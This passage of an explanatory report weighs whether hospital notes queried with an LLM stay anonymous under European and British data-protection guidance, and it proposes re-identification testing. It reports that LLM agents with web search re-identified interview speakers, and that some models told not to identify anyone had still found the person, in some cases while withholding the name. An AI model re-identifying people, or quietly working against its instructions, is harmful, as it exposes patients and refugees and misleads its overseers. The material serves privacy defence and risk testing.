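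| Weights | Not held; probably personal if returned | As for the institute | Probably personal until tests show otherwise: a small dataset is easy to memorise | Unclear: depends on what the model memorised |

The conclusion about the hospital's text is firm. The hospital never receives the other copies, and the EDPB sees no need to assess data for an organisation that has no realistic access to it. But if the institute sent the vectors or logs back, the hospital could match them to its originals.

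It is fairly certain that the verdicts for the provider follow those for the institute, because the provider works on the institute's instructions. The hospital's ability to identify patients does not affect these verdicts.

Whether an outsider could identify the woman from the text is clear for some readers but not for others. Her note is more revealing than the table of diagnoses in the EDPB's example, because someone who knew her story could recognise it without knowing she had been to the hospital. Deciding whether such a person is likely to get hold of a leaked copy takes judgement.

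The institute's verdicts are the most debatable. Its staff have never met the patients and have no list of them, and most patients have probably published nothing about their diabetes. But an automated web search costs a few dollars, and the notes count as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for all 1,200 patients. One newspaper report or court ruling could be enough to identify one of them. Until someone has tested whether patients can be identified from the notes, it is safer to treat the notes as personal data.

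The institute should also switch off web search in its LLM tool. When Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone, some gave no correct names but still retrieved pages about the right person for up to 62% of the interviews. In 37% of the replies that withheld a name, the model had already found it. The models had also been told to find the speaker, so an ordinary research question is less likely to have this effect. But if it did, the patient's details would go to a search company and her name could end up in the institute's logs.

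### Changing one condition at a time

| Change | Verdicts that move | Cost to the research |
|---|---|---|
| Run the LLM on the institute's computers | The provider no longer holds anything | Hardware and perhaps a weaker model |
| Use a closed research environment with checked exports | The institute's text, vectors and logs become arguably anonymous, and exported answers probably anonymous | Small groups disappear from published results |
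| Use broader categories for origin and route | None, unless the injuries also become vaguer | No comparison of countries or routes |
| Remove the rarest records | The institute's remaining text, vectors and logs may become anonymous | No findings about the patients removed |
| Do not fine-tune | The weights no longer exist | Probably little |

Switching to a local model would not change the institute's own verdicts, because it still has the notes. The institute would also need suitable computers. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Using self hosted large language models LLMs securely in government* (2025) reports that some of the department's teams ran openly available models on ordinary processors, but more powerful models needed graphics processors. Whether a local model is good enough depends on the task, so the institute would have to compare its answers with the hosted model's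 on a sample of questions.

In a closed research environment, the notes stay on a locked system without internet access, and a reviewer checks everything that leaves it. Staff cannot paste a note into a web-search agent, but they could remember a striking story and look it up at home. The EDPB warns that access restrictions alone do not make data anonymous, so the institute would still have to consider what its staff know and can do. The verdict therefore becomes only "arguably anonymous".

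Researchers inside such an environment can keep most of the detail. *Statistical Disclosure Control for microdata produced from social survey data*, from the Government Analysis Function, which supports analysts in the British civil service, requires only minimal alteration of data in a secure setting. Detail is lost when results leave the environment. *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023), from OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English health records, raised the threshold for suppressing small counts to seven and also requires rounding. If the 40 refugees came from ten countries, the counts for most of those countries would be suppressed in a published table.

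Some environments would not accept the project. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to data from long-running British population studies, currently bans them from bringing in a trained AI model or taking one out, so the institute could not use an LLM to query the notes there. The Health Informatics Centre's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes a more flexible approach in Scotland, where researchers may take a model out after a risk assessment and a technical review.

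*Machine learning models in trusted research environments* describes that review as specialist work with many unresolved issues. According to DARE UK's *Research Exemplars*, a £422,343 project led by the University of Edinburgh is developing tools to check language models trained on clinical notes and similar text. Until such tools exist, an institute that fine-tunes a model in a closed environment should expect to keep it there.

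**Broader categories.** Suppose the hospital replaces "Eritrea" with "outside the EU", "Tigrinya interpreter" with "interpreter" and "Libya" with "on the journey". Her district has 6,000 residents born outside the EU, and the shares of women, people in their thirties and people with diabetes are the same as among the Eritreans. The expected number of matching women rises from about one to

6,000 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 14.

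But if one in ten of them has a healed forearm fracture, the number falls back to about 1.4. The hospital would have to describe her injuries less precisely too, and a researcher could then no longer study whether pain from an old fracture keeps patients from exercising.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured this trade-off on 53 interviews about work with AI. They chose interviews whose speakers an AI agent had already identified. Their method, AURA, uses an LLM with web search to find the details that could identify a speaker, masks them, and has an LLM write vaguer replacements. Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers. To measure how useful the text remained, the researchers paired facts about each speaker with points the speaker had made, and had another LLM check how many of the 4,758 pairs it could still recover.

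| Method | Speakers identified (of 53) | Pairs of facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, which removes names and similar details | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| LLM with a detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| LLM with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier LLM method with repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |

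The ranges in the middle column show the results for the three attacking models. The detailed instruction probably did worse than the short one because it also listed what to preserve. AURA did much better than Presidio but lost about a quarter of the pairs. It worked equally well with openly available models, so a hospital could run it without sending its notes to anyone.

Even a result of zero does not prove anonymity. With 53 interviews, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, which would be 60 of the hospital's 1,200 patients. This comparison errs on the side of caution because Li and colleagues deliberately chose people who were easy to find. They did not test medical notes, where replacing a phrase with a vaguer one could change a diagnosis.

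**Removing the rarest records.** The hospital could remove the records of the 40 refugees and of anyone with a very rare disease. This would help the remaining patients' notes qualify as anonymous, but other records would then be the rarest, so the hospital would have to check the notes again after each round of removals.

Readers of the study might never notice that the refugees' records were missing. If diabetes is poorly controlled in 60% of the refugees and 30% of the other 1,160 patients, the overall rate is 31%, and removing the refugees lowers it only to 30%. But the study would no longer show that poor control is twice as common among refugees. A better option is to study the rare records in a closed environment, with the GDPR's full protection.

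Leaving out fine-tuning is the easiest change to recommend. Retrieval already gives the LLM the relevant notes, and the institute can explain the hospital's abbreviations in the prompt. A fine-tuned model might interpret the notes slightly more accurately, but the institute would have to test it for memorisation and might have to retrain it whenever a patient's records had to be removed.

### Testing the result by attempted re-identification

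Many of these verdicts are qualified with "probably", but the institute can check the facts they depend on. It can ask people to try to identify the patients and count how often they succeed.

Such tests have also mattered in court. Tudor, Cornish and Spicer describe a case in which the Department of Health withheld small counts from British abortion statistics to protect patients. In 2011 the High Court ruled that the figures were not personal data, largely because the department had no practical evidence that anyone could identify a patient from them.

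*Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013) describes a test run before the census results came out. Eighteen people, nearly all of them staff of the statistics office, each had about three and a half hours, a laptop with census tables for an area they knew, another with internet access, and up to £50 for paid websites. They made more than 50 claims to have recognised someone. Claims made with 60–79% confidence were right 67% of the time, but claims made with at least 80% confidence were right only 47% of the time, perhaps because there were so few of them. All but one of the claims concerned people the testers said they knew. The only claim that started from information on the internet was wrong.

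Census tables contain far less detail than doctors' notes, and the office had deliberately swapped some households between areas. The test also predates AI search agents. Its results are still a good reason to include testers who know something about the patients, because strangers alone would have found almost nothing.

**Who attempts it.** UKAN's *Building disclosure scenarios* (2020), from the UK Anonymisation Network, suggests setting out each attacker's motivation, means, opportunity and target before the test. The institute could use three kinds of tester:

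- An outside investigator with AI agents and the open web, who starts from a note and looks for the person.
- Someone in the role of a neighbour, who knows a patient's approximate age, nationality and diabetes and looks for the note.
- Someone in the role of a foreign official, who has an invented prison file based on the patient's true history.

The investigator starts with a record and tries to identify the person, while the other two start with a person and try to find their record. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* recommends considering both directions. The testers should also look for leftover identifiers and try to reverse the patient codes, since *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* lists de-identification errors, unique sequences of events and broken codes as the main routes to re-identification.

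The investigator should have outside data from news archives, social media and published court rulings. The hospital can use its original records to supply the facts a neighbour would know. Nobody should question real neighbours or members of the exile community, because that could reveal that a refugee is a patient. Web searches also leave traces, and Tudor and colleagues warned their testers that some websites let people pay to see who has looked them up. For the same reason, the AI agents should run on a local model where possible, and their search queries should not contain whole sentences from the notes.

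A hospital staff member then checks the claims against the original records. The test itself processes personal data, so the hospital needs a legal basis for it.

**What to report.** Suppose the testers try to identify all 40 refugees and a random sample of 160 other patients. These results are invented:

| Group | Patients | Attempts | Confident claims | Correct claims | Attempts that succeeded |
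|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees | 40 | 40 | 9 | 6 | 15% |
| Other patients | 1,160 | 160 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

If nobody else is identifiable, the testers can identify 6 of the 1,200 patients, or 0.5%. The rarest records need a separate result because this average alone would hide a risk of 15% for the refugees. A purely random sample of 200 patients would probably have included only six or seven refugees, and the testers might easily have identified none of them.

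The testers identified none of the other patients, but that result is compatible with about 20 identifiable people among the 1,160. Two thirds of the confident claims about refugees were correct, so an official could act on them. The notes would be personal data for anyone with the same means as the testers.

The report should state how many people the testers had to choose from, because a trial on a small extract can exaggerate the risk in the full collection. *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data* describes software that took a heart recording from a known person and looked for that person's recording in an anonymised database. It was right 96.3% of the time with 100 recordings, 87.5% with 1,000 and 40% with 20,000.

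### British and European guidance on testing

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, tells organisations to use a "motivated intruder" test. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes this intruder as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone, has access to sources such as the internet, libraries, public documents and AI chatbots, and may question people who know more. An organisation can run the test itself, hire outsiders or do both.

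The regulator's 2012 code, as Tudor and colleagues summarise it, assumed an intruder with no prior knowledge and no specialist hacking skills. The current guidance also covers estranged partners and stalkers, including what they already know, and the possibility that someone who values the data highly may use specialist equipment or commit crimes.

The EDPB's draft asks organisations to apply the three criteria using current re-identification techniques and to document their testing, but it does not prescribe an intruder test like the ICO's. The ICO assumes that the intruder has a motive, and the EDPB similarly warns against assuming that nobody has one. Both disregard lucky guesses, so testers must record their confidence before they learn whether they were right. Neither regulator sets a percentage that counts as a pass.

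For refugees, the EDPB's list of possible attackers is more useful because it includes foreign intelligence agencies. A test with a "reasonably competent" member of the public shows little about what such an agency could do. The British guidance gives more practical advice on organising a test, and a German hospital could use its method although the guidance is not binding on it.

The ICO may change its guidance, which it is reviewing because of a data law passed in June 2025. The European draft may also change. Its consultation closed on 30 October 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's summary, *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

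### When to repeat the test

The ICO recommends a new assessment when new attacks or relevant datasets appear, before anyone new receives the data, and when the purpose of using the data changes. In one of its examples, a public authority releases statistics about a programme for three years but withholds them in the fourth. By then the programme has fewer participants, and a high-profile event has put more information about them in the news and given people a reason to look for them. The hospital's notes could similarly become riskier, for example if a newspaper interviewed one of the refugees.

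The institute should also repeat the test when new models are released, because they may identify people whom earlier models missed. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 identified 26 speakers from the text that Presidio had cleaned, while GPT-5.4-mini identified 40. Testing only with GPT-5.1 would have missed at least 14 people. Each test should use several models, including openly available ones that an attacker could run without restrictions.

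The assessment should also check how reliable each model's stated confidence is. Wen and Li found that 44% of the names Gemini 3.1 Pro gave with "high" confidence were right, compared with 97% of those given with "very high" confidence. The gap was much smaller for some other models. Without web search, Kimi K3's high-confidence answers covered 12.3% of the interviews instead of 39.4%, so a test without it could badly underestimate the risk.

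No rule sets how often to test. A sensible minimum would be once a year and after any major release of a model that can search the web. The forum experiment cost $1 to $4 per person, so 200 attempts with one model would cost $200 to $800, not counting the time needed to check the answers. The institute can use the same 200 patients each time, so that a higher success rate points to better attacks or new outside information rather than a different sample.

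If a later test identifies someone, the institute can restrict access, make the notes vaguer or delete them, and then replace the vectors. It cannot do this for copies that have already leaked or for a model that others have downloaded.
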